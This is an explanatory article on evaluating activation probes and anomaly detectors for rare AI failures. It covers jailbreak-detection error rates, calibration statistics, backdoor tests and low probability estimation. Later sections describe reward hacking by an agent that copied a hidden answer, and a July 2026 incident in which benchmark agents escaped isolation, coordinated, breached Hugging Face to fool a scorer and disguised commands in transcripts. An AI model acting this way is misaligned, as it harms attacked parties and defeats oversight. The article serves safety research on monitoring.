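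The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected is a compromise. It takes an attention-weighted average over each run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest:

score = max over t of (Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ), with j running from t − 9 to t,

where vⱼ is the suspicion at token j and αⱼ its attention weight. (The full version has ten such pairs of weights and first passes the activations through a small neural network.) They also had AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, try about 2,500 designs. Its best design did about as well as the selected probe and also used something close to MultiMax.

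These are the error rates of three probes trained on short prompts and of Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a separate monitor:

| | Linear probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms: ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms: legitimate security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False alarms: ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
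| Missed: short attacks | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed: long attacks | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed: attacks spread over several turns | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed: known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed: attacks that an AI model disguised as stories | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The linear probe missed nearly every long attack, yet its false-alarm rate was lower on long prompts than on short ones. Counting alarms wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the probe would have raised fewer alarms than usual. An AI agent on a long task builds up a long context, so a probe for harmful actions could fail the same way if its training examples were all short.

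The researchers set each probe's threshold by giving false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as much weight as missed attacks. This amounts to raising an alarm when a score is more than ten times as likely for an attack as for an ordinary prompt. The earlier cost rule gave the same threshold for a billion-dollar failure that occurs once in a billion actions. The system in that example would raise about 70,000 false alarms a day at the selected probe's false-alarm rate on ordinary short prompts.

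Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the probes now running in public versions of Gemini. The error rates come from test sets, not from live traffic. The researchers also say their techniques don't much reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Following the probe with a language model

Because a probe takes so little computation, it can check every case and pass some to a slower monitor. McKenzie and colleagues passed on the cases whose probe scores were closest to the median, then averaged the two monitors' scores. When the second monitor was a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, sending it 40% of the cases worked as well as sending it all of them. A probe combined with a second monitor performed nearly as well as the best language model and used less computation.

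This way of choosing cases makes sense only because half of the test cases were high-stakes, so the median fell where the probe was least certain. When failures are one in a billion, the median case is ordinary, and the second monitor would mostly check cases that nobody had reason to doubt. McKenzie and colleagues say they wouldn't recommend this method for a deployed system.

Kramár and colleagues instead used two thresholds, relying on the probe alone when its score was very low or very high and on Gemini when the score was in between. Passing about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than either monitor alone, although the uncertainty was large enough that this ranking could be wrong. Another setting matched or beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost.

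In both designs, a failure that the probe confidently scores as normal never reaches the second monitor, a language model. For example, if 10% of failures score below the probe's lower threshold, the pair can catch at most 90%, however good the second monitor is. Lowering that threshold to catch a rare catastrophe also sends more ordinary cases to the second monitor, which reduces the savings.

### Learning from a handful of failures

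If people catch an AI system attempting something dangerous, they may have one or two real examples and almost unlimited examples of normal behaviour. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) tests whether adding more normal examples improves probes. It compares probes trained on equal numbers of positive and negative examples with probes trained on the same few positives and many more negatives.

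One task was to recognise spam emails from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. The other used a benchmark called MASK, in which pressure in the prompt leads a model to give an answer that contradicts what it says when asked neutrally. There the probes read Llama 3.3 70B's activations during its own answers. These were the average gains from the extra negatives, for the five best kinds of probe:

| Test | Positive examples | Change in AUROC | Change in catch rate at 1% false alarms |
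|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails, 1,750 negatives | 1 to 10 | +0.045 | +9.3 points |
| Dishonest answers, 340 negatives | 1 to 10 | +0.055 | +3.4 points |
| Spam emails | 50 to 150 | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
| Dishonest answers | 50 to 150 | +0.007 | +4.1 points |
| Email probes tested on spam text messages | 1 to 10 | +0.012 | −3.1 points |

The last row is the most relevant to unfamiliar failures. Training on the extra emails improved the probes' performance on emails but didn't clearly improve it on text messages.

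The earlier invented example, in which a failure moves 4,096 independent activations by 6 standard deviations in one direction, shows why both kinds of label matter. A Mahalanobis detector, which doesn't know the direction, reached an AUROC of only 0.61. A probe can estimate the direction by subtracting the average normal case from the average failure, as Anthropic's probes did with their "yes" and "no" answers. The estimate contains noise from both averages, and unlimited normal cases remove only one source of it:

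| Labelled failures | AUROC with as many normal cases | AUROC with unlimited normal cases | Catch rate at 1 in 100,000 false alarms, unlimited normal cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.998 | 44% |

Real activations are correlated, which can make the task easier or harder. But the calculation shows how a probe trained on a handful of examples can have a respectable AUROC and still be nearly useless at the thresholds that very rare failures require.

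Tyagi and Heimersheim also tried having a language model write more positive examples. On spam, doubling the number of examples this way raised the catch rate at 1% false alarms by about 10 points, roughly as much as doubling the number of real examples. Increasing the number ten or twenty times usually made the probes worse, perhaps because they learned the style of the generated text. Larger Qwen3 models tended to need fewer positive examples, though not consistently.

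The researchers acknowledge that spam is a simple concept for a modern language model, and that detecting it doesn't guarantee that probes can detect a new and complex kind of misalignment. Their test sets contained equal numbers of positives and negatives, which doesn't distort either measure but leaves open how the probes would do at rates far below 1%. Collecting ten attempts at an irreversible act would also be harder than collecting ten spam emails, because somebody would have to catch each attempt in time.

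### From probe scores to alarms

Gao tested what happens when a developer has to fix a probe's threshold before seeing the test cases. In two of four settings, activations clearly helped. One used McKenzie and colleagues' risky conversations. The other asked whether Llama 3.2 3B was about to refuse a request. Gao compared a monitor that used only the text, one that used only activations and one that combined them:

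| Monitor | Risky conversations caught, 5% limit | Risky conversations caught, 10% limit | Refusals caught, 5% limit | Refusals caught, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 38% | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| Activations | 50% | 65% | 72% | 78% |
| Both | 64% | 74% | 72% | 78% |

The limits are the highest false-alarm rates that the thresholds were meant to allow. Adding activations helped most for risky conversations at the stricter limit, but the text monitor there was a simple model of word patterns, and a language model might have done as well without activations. About a fifth of the refusal requests were also in the training data, but on the rest, adding activations raised the catch rate at the 5% limit from 62% to 71%.

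The third setting comes closest to a harmful act by an AI agent. An agent based on Qwen2.5 7B read material containing hidden malicious instructions, and the monitor had to predict whether the agent would carry them out. Each case consisted of up to ten attempts at the same task. A monitor that averaged activations over the whole prompt had an AUROC of 0.922, but at its 5% limit it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. If its true catch rate had been above about 8%, it would probably have caught at least one.

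The AUROC compares single attempts, while the threshold had to keep false alarms low over whole cases. One high-scoring safe attempt is enough to cause a false alarm in a case, so the threshold had to be higher than for single attempts. Gao had also planned this monitor as a secondary analysis, and the test had slightly fewer unsafe cases than the minimum of 40 Gao had set.

The main monitor read only the last token before the agent's next step. At the 5% limit, it caught two of the 38 cases. At the 10% limit, it caught 20 but raised false alarms on 14 of 75 cases with safe attempts (18.7%). The combined monitor caught 22 and raised 15 false alarms (20.0%), the same as the text monitor, which used no activations. The extra false alarms are unlikely to be due to chance. Gao calculates that the main monitor had only about a 0.17% chance of raising so many if the test cases had come from the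 same distribution as the calibration cases.

The full text and the model's parameters determine the activations, so in principle the activations add no information for someone who has both. Gao gives a short proof of this. In practice, a probe may still need less data or computation than a monitor that starts from the text. The proof doesn't rule out failures that no practical text monitor could detect, and McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether such failures exist.

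Training a probe for the false-alarm rates that matter may help more than improving its AUROC. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao optimized a probe's ranking of cases only where the false-alarm rate was below 10%. This lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit its catch rate rose from 78% to 81% and its false-alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. The approach failed at the 5% limit, where the catch rate fell from 72% to 57%.

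### When the data or the model changes

A probe can lose accuracy on new data even if the monitored model stays the same. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), ordinary probes trained on one collection of maths problems reached an AUROC of only 0.63 on another. Describing each case by its similarity to a fixed set of reference examples raised the AUROC to 0.753.

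*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that even benign updates to a model can change a probe's false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold while hardly changing its AUROC, so a developer who rechecks only the AUROC will miss most of the damage. Checking for any change in the data caught most of the updates that damaged the probe, but also raised an alarm on about half of those that didn't. Running trusted, harmless prompts through the updated model to estimate the false-alarm rate at the threshold in use worked better. This check needs no examples of failure, but it also can't show whether the updated probe still detects failures.

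## What test results would show that a detector catches such failures?

A convincing test would use many independent failures that resemble the dangerous ones. The detector's builders would finalize the detector and its threshold before anyone chose those failures, and would measure how often it raises false alarms on real traffic. None of the experiments described so far does all of this.

### How many failures the detector must catch

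Suppose a detector catches all k failures in a test, and the failures are independent. The calculation that certifies a false-alarm rate also gives the highest miss rate q that this result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/k) ≈ 3/k.

A detector that catches 30 failures out of 30 could still miss almost 10% of them in the long run, and showing a miss rate below 1% takes 299. A test can tolerate a few misses if it is larger:

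| Misses in the test | Failures needed to show a miss rate below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

These numbers apply only at the threshold used in the test, since a stricter one would miss more failures.

The failures also have to be independent, which is the harder condition to meet. Suppose researchers plant a different backdoor in each of ten models and test 30 prompts on each, and the detector catches all 300 failures. If its misses were scattered at random over prompts, its miss rate would be below 1%. But if it always catches either every failure of a given model or none, the 300 prompts are worth only ten, and the miss rate could be as high as 26%. A standard formula covers the cases in between:

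effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the total number of prompts, m is the number per model and ρ measures how alike the results for one model are. With ρ = 0.5, the 300 prompts are worth about 19.

The Alice and Bob experiments suggest that ρ is high, because the same detector was nearly perfect on some faulty rules and no better than chance on others. Many prompts from one altered model should therefore count as one kind of failure. Johnston and colleagues altered two models on ten tasks each, which produced 20 altered models. Even if one detector had worked on all 20, and they were independent, it could still fail on about 14% of such models.

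A test result for one kind of failure doesn't extend to other kinds, however many cases are tested. The formula relies on the tested failures being a random sample of the ones that matter, and nobody can draw a random sample of future catastrophes. So the choice of test failures matters at least as much as their number.

### Which failures to test on

Backdoors are the easiest failures to produce, even in tiny models. The Alignment Research Center post argues that any method for detecting mechanistic anomalies should be able to catch them, so failing on backdoors would be strong evidence against a detector. Catching them is weaker evidence that a detector would catch real failures, because a real failure may not have a separate mechanism as a backdoor does.

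There are also two kinds of backdoor test. In one, the detector receives an input and must determine whether it triggers the backdoor. In the other, used in a public competition called the Trojan Detection Challenge, the detector receives only a model and must determine whether it contains a backdoor. Christiano expects the first kind to be radically easier, so a good score on it is little evidence that a detector would do well on the second.

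He also proposes a less artificial test, in which an ordinary model produces the same behaviour for different reasons that nobody planted:

| Behaviour | Reason in the trusted cases | New reason |
|---|---|---|
| A character in a story screams | The model represents the character as scared | The model represents the character as excited |
| The model says that at least one of two statements is true | It represents the first as true | It represents the second as true |
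| After an event at 12:03, the model puts another at 12:04 | It represents them as a minute apart | It represents the second as scheduled for almost exactly 24 hours later |

Both reasons in each row come from ordinary training, as the reasons behind a scheming model's actions would. But the test needs labels for which reason applies, and these are harder to get than labels for a backdoor. For the two statements, a researcher could ask the model about each separately and keep only the cases in which it accepts exactly one. For the scream, the rest of the story might show which reason applies, but the detector could then respond only to the words that show excitement. The new reasons are also harmless and fairly common, so success would show that a detector can be sensitive enough, but not that it picks out danger.

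Small simulated worlds more closely resemble the case of the diamond in the vault. One of Christiano's examples uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A pattern called a glider moves diagonally across the grid, passing one sensor and reaching another exactly 200 steps later. A model learns to predict the sensors from cases in which a single glider always explains this timing. The detector has to flag cases in which two separate gliders happen to hit the sensors 200 steps apart. Researchers can see the whole grid, so they always know which cases the detector should flag. However, the model is far simpler than one that could plan a betrayal.

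Another option is to test the detector on a model whose training rewarded misbehaviour, such as the one that learned to describe disfavoured loan applicants more critically. Researchers don't have to design the misbehaviour in detail, and sometimes they don't intend it. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library by testing inputs against a hidden copy. The agent exploited a flaw in the set-up to access the hidden copy, copied the answer and was rewarded, which reinforced the behaviour.

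An agent like this probably cheats using many of the same mechanisms it uses to solve problems honestly, so it tests the usual-reason objection better than a backdoor does. Its cheating still differs from a treacherous turn, the failure people fear most, because training reinforced the cheating when it happened and earned reward, whereas a treacherous turn might never happen in training.

Each of these tests therefore lacks something that a real catastrophe may have. A detector that passed all of them would still be more credible than one that passed the same number of tests on backdoors alone, because testing on several different kinds of failure is more likely to reveal what a detector misses.

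### Fixing the detector before choosing the failures

A developer who can adjust a detector after seeing the test failures can make it look better than it is. Suppose a team builds ten detectors, each of which misses 10% of failures. Each has about a 4% chance of catching all 30 failures in a test. If their misses are independent, the chance that at least one catches all 30 is about 35%. A perfect score is therefore weak evidence if the team reports only its best detector.

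Gao's test of hidden instructions shows how to avoid this. Gao fixed the layer, the features and the thresholds, then ran 1,190 planned attempts once. Gao didn't replace the 25 attempts that did not finish, or add cases when the test fell just short of its planned minimum. Early results on the training cases had suggested that activations added nothing to the text monitor, but Gao still tested the declared monitors. Keeping to the plan makes the disappointing result more believable, and would have made a good result more believable too.

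Order matters even more when someone is trying to defeat the detector. The Alignment Research Center post suggests making the defender commit to a detection method before an attacker decides how to insert the backdoor. Christiano writes that defenders reliably winning this game would be meaningful evidence that people can distinguish different mechanisms inside a model. Keenan and colleagues point out that activation-based detectors can be vulnerable to obfuscation, in which harmful behaviour comes with activations that look normal.

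Such a test could have one team hand over a finished detector and its threshold, and a second team produce the failures. The second team could use several of the kinds described above and keep some secret for testing later detectors. It can still test detectors only on failures it can think of and produce.

### False alarms on real traffic

To estimate how many false alarms a detector will raise in use, a developer could run it on real traffic for months, without letting it block anything, and count the alarms. Nearly all of them would be false, so the count would be a good estimate even without checking each one. Benchmarks can't provide this estimate because their normal cases are usually a small, tidy selection.

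The average over those months isn't enough, because it can hide days with too many alarms to review. Suppose a team can review 100 alarms a day, and the detector raises 70 a day for 29 days and 970 on the thirtieth. It averages exactly 100, but on the last day 870 cases go unreviewed. New software or an unusual event may have changed what the system was doing that day, and failures may be most likely at such times. A long trial is more likely to include these days, since some changes, such as the new calendar year in Xu's example, come only once a year.

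The average can also hide differences between groups of users or tasks. In Gao's test of hidden instructions, the text monitor had a false-alarm rate of 2.7% at a threshold meant to give 5%. Both false alarms came from tasks that used Slack, a workplace messaging service, where the rate was 14.3%. Two alarms are too few to establish a pattern, but Gao notes that every correct alarm at that threshold also came from Slack tasks. The test therefore gave no evidence that the monitor protects the other tasks, although a reader could conclude from the overall figures that it does.

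Real traffic contains almost no failures, so it can't show what fraction of failures a detector catches. But the developer could mix recorded test failures in with the alarms from real traffic. That would test whether reviewers recognise a failure after days or weeks of looking at false alarms, which a test of the detector alone doesn't measure.

### From a readable signal to a valid alarm

Gao arranges the claims one can make for an activation monitor into three levels, each of which needs more evidence than the one before:

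| Claim | Evidence required | Which of Gao's four tests supported it |
|---|---|---|
| The activations contain a readable signal | A probe fixed beforehand ranks unseen cases well | All four |
| The activations improve on other monitors | Adding them helps a competitive monitor that has the same text at the same moment | Risky conversations and refusals |
| The alarm is valid | A threshold fixed on independent cases keeps false alarms within the limit, catches enough failures and goes on working in use | None |

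Before making any of these claims, a developer has to specify what the monitor predicts, when it takes its reading and which cases count as separate. They also have to specify what counts as one alarm, which monitor it will be compared with, the calibration data and the costs. Changing any of these afterwards changes the claim. For example, if a probe recognises dangerous topics in a user's request, calling it a detector of harmful actions makes a different claim, which its ability to recognise topics doesn't support.

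The second level depends on how much activations add to the text monitor. For risky conversations, adding them raised the catch rate by 26 points at the 5% limit (95% interval 15 to 43). At the 10% limit, the interval was −2 to 22, so there may have been no gain. For refusals, the intervals at both limits were above zero. For hidden instructions, adding activations lowered the catch rate at the 5% limit from 5.3% to 2.6%, a difference of one case.

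Gao's fourth test shows why a low false-alarm rate can be meaningless. An agent used business software through a web browser, and the monitor predicted before each action whether the run would go wrong. Its AUROC was 0.874. But the test had too few independent groups of normal tasks to certify even a 10% false-alarm rate, so Gao's procedure set no threshold and the monitor raised no alarms. It therefore had no false alarms, but it also caught no failures.

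To reach the third level, a monitor also had to catch at least 80% of failures at both the 5% and 10% limits. None did, although the combined monitor for refusals came close at the 10% limit. Gao leaves open the possibility that activation monitors can work. Two of the tests used benchmarks whose results were already known, the other two had too few cases, and all four used fairly small models.

High-stakes failures would need stricter limits than these. Even a monitor that met them might not prevent harm, because that depends on what happens after the alarm. Gao treats this as a separate question and cites a monitor with an AUROC of 0.94 whose interventions could make an agent succeed less often.

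### Replaying a real incident

Detectors can be tested on recorded incidents, which are failures that nobody designed as tests. In a replay, testers run a detector over the record of an incident as if it were happening live and note when the detector would have raised an alarm.

The best-documented candidate is a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. Agents that were supposed to be isolated reached the internet by exploiting a flaw in an internal service for software packages, and they broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026)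 that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

OpenAI's technical report doesn't describe any monitor that reads activations, although it doesn't specify what the company's safety classifiers read. METR mainly analysed text, namely more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. The incident therefore provides no published evidence for or against anomaly detectors on internal computation.

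OpenAI also reports replays of other monitors. Its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, and a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each transcript tested. These results are encouraging, but the company revised the first monitor after the incident, so that replay didn't test a detector built before the failure. The report also gives no false-alarm rates for the replays, which matter because a monitor that alerted the security team about every agent would also have caught this attack.

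An alarm does not prevent a failure unless people act on it. On June 27, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package service as a message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. A second alert, on July 5, led to repairs, and the tests resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists these among the signs that the company missed or failed to act on. A replay that counted the June alert as a success would have measured whether an alarm was raised, not whether the failure was prevented. OpenAI now expects teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

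Someone with access could still test an activation detector by replaying the incident. OpenAI has kept the models in restricted storage and could recompute their activations even if nobody saved them, because a model's parameters and the text it processed determine its activations. As in any other test, the testers would have to finalize the detector beforehand and also run it on agents that did the same tasks without joining the attack. Those agents would be difficult normal cases, since legitimate work on ExploitGym also consists of breaking into software.

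Choosing the trusted set would be harder. OpenAI found that both cheating and attempts to probe systems outside the task had become more common over the training runs that led to the main model involved. Serious unauthorised communication between agents also rose sharply during one run. If a detector's builders had used ordinary records from that training as the trusted set, the detector might have learned to treat the early steps of the attack as normal.

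Anyone labelling the test cases would also have to establish what each agent really did, because transcripts can be inaccurate. METR found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so that a transcript showed one command where the agent had run another. This was all on a small scale, and according to OpenAI, none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its monitors ultimately read.

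Even a perfect result on a replay of the incident would be weak statistical evidence, because the 700 attacking agents shared tools, credentials and instructions and so count as one failure. With k = 1, the formula allows a miss rate of up to 95%. The incident is also a poor test of whether a detector can catch deception that a model doesn't write down, because OpenAI says the models were highly explicit about their attempts at deception in their written reasoning. A collection of incidents from different companies and models would be much more informative.

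### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

Another line of research tries to estimate how often a model would fail without waiting for a failure. In low probability estimation, researchers choose a distribution of inputs D and a checker C that outputs 1 if the model's response M(x) is catastrophic. They want to know

P = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D.

When P is very small, ordinary sampling will probably find no failures. Jones and colleagues' *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* extrapolates from the queries most likely to cause a failure, but over at most three orders of magnitude.

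ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes experiments by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton on a simple version of the problem. They took small language models with one, two or four layers and estimated how often each would output a particular token next. The true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Each method could use only about as much computation as 65,000 runs of the model, so simple sampling would nearly always have estimated zero. The researchers knew the true probabilities because they had separately run the models many more times.

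One approach, importance sampling, makes the rare event common and then corrects for having done so. If p(x) is the probability of an input under D and q(x) its probability under the new distribution, then

P = the average, over inputs drawn from q, of (p(x)/q(x)) × C(M(x)).

Suppose a model fails only when two particular words both appear in its input, and each word appears independently in 1 of every 1,000 inputs. The failure rate is then one in a million. If researchers instead include each word in half of the test inputs, independently, a quarter of those inputs cause a failure. Each failure gets a weight of (0.001/0.5)², or four in a million. Multiplying this weight by the quarter of inputs that fail recovers the original rate of one in a million.

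In practice nobody knows which words matter. Wu and Hilton's simpler method uses the model's gradients to find tokens that tend to make the target more likely, treating each token position separately. Their other method takes a random walk through whole inputs, favouring those that give the target a high score, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter only together. The simpler method did better on the smaller models, while the random walk did better on the larger ones.

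Importance sampling works only if the search finds some failures, but activation extrapolation doesn't need any. It fits a distribution to the model's activations or output scores on ordinary inputs and calculates how much of that distribution lies in the region where the failure would occur. The simplest version records how far the target output's score falls below the highest score. If this shortfall is normally distributed with a mean of 10 points and a standard deviation of 2, the target output would have the highest score on about one in 3.5 million inputs.

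A more elaborate version splits each list of activations into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs. With 10,000 inputs, this gives 100 million combinations. Suppose the target occurs only when an unusual first part is combined with an unusual second part, and each appears in ten inputs but never in the same one. Then 100 combinations produce the target, so the estimate is one in a million, even though no real input produced it. The estimate is wrong if the two parts tend to be unusual together, because the method treats them as independent.

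Both kinds of importance sampling gave better estimates than the recombination method, which beat the bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than giving the same answer every time. These comparisons make all the methods look somewhat better than they are, because the researchers first corrected each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the known answers. That correction wouldn't be possible when estimating the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe, because there would be no known answers.

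ARC remains more interested in activation extrapolation, because searching for inputs that cause a failure can be hopeless. For example, a model might output a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Finding an input that produces a given code is infeasible, but researchers can easily estimate the chance of that code by treating the output as random. For testing detectors, however, importance sampling has the advantage of producing actual inputs that cause the failure, which researchers could use to measure a catch rate.

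The experiments still differ greatly from real catastrophes. Wu and Hilton drew each input token independently, whereas tokens in real text depend on each other, and the failure was producing a single token, which a simple filter could block. A harmful plan might unfold over thousands of tokens and depend on how the outside world responds.

Matolcsi doubts that the approach will ever get that far. He imagines a model that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, where each property appears in two out of 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together about eight times in a trillion. If they always occur together, the rate is two in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. The true rate depends on how people write prompts, and studying the model may not reveal it. ARC usually replies that its estimates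 need only be as good as what the model has learned about such patterns. Matolcsi finds it unclear what that means, despite having worked at ARC for a year.

He also repeats Christiano's example of a scheming model that waits to act until it reads the factors of a 617-digit number that nobody can yet factorise. Any input distribution that researchers construct today gives the correct factors an astronomically small probability, so even an accurate estimate of the probability of failure would be near zero. That probability could be high once someone has factorised the number. Matolcsi still sees promise in a more modest use of the estimates, in which researchers search for input distributions where the estimate is high and then train the model to lower it.

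Estimating catastrophe rates has nonetheless become more central to ARC's plans than detecting anomalies. One of its researchers describes a method ARC hopes to develop, in which researchers would record structure as it forms during a model's training and use that record to improve an estimate of how the model behaves. They would then calculate the probability of catastrophic failure and train the model until that probability is acceptably low. The description lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an "(Optional)" ingredient.

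The estimates are meant to be "mechanistic", which roughly means never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles what has been seen. The researcher illustrates this with the share of numbers below 2³⁰, about a billion, that have an even number of prime factors. If someone checks 100 numbers and finds that 60 do, a sampling estimate would be 60%. A mechanistic estimate could start from a general argument that the share should be about half and use the 100 results only for the numbers checked, so it would stay almost exactly at 50%. The aim is to avoid treating a model's good behaviour in tests as evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, since it may behave well only while people are testing it.

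*Returning to ARC* calls the plan a gamble. The plan relies on every computational phenomenon having a good explanation, which ARC's executive director considers very likely, and on explanations for neural networks being practical to find, which he considers less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems that broadly surpass humans make its work obsolete. If the plan fails, he thinks ARC has a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

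A success would complement a detector rather than replace it, since a failure rate doesn't identify which case is the failure. It could show whether a model needs a detector at all, and how strict the threshold should be. The different kinds of evidence support different claims:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No misses on 299 independent failures | A miss rate below 1% for that kind of failure at that threshold | Other kinds of failure |
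| Success on planted backdoors | The detector can notice a mechanism that someone added | Failures that use the model's ordinary mechanisms |
| Success on natural mechanism distinctions | The detector can separate reasons that arose in ordinary training | Whether harmful plans differ from normal work in the same way |
| Success on models whose training rewarded misbehaviour | The detector can catch misbehaviour that nobody designed in detail | Betrayals that never occurred in training |
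| A detector fixed before the failures were chosen | The result doesn't come from tuning to the test | Failures that the testers couldn't produce |
| Months of alarms on real traffic | The reviewers' workload and how it varies | The catch rate |
| A valid alarm on Gao's third level | The threshold works for a stated task and alarm unit | Whether the response prevents harm |
| Replay of a real incident | The detector would have raised an alarm in time in that case | Other incidents, and whether anyone would have acted |
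| Low probability estimation | A rough failure rate without observed failures, so far in very small models | Large models, real inputs and long plans |
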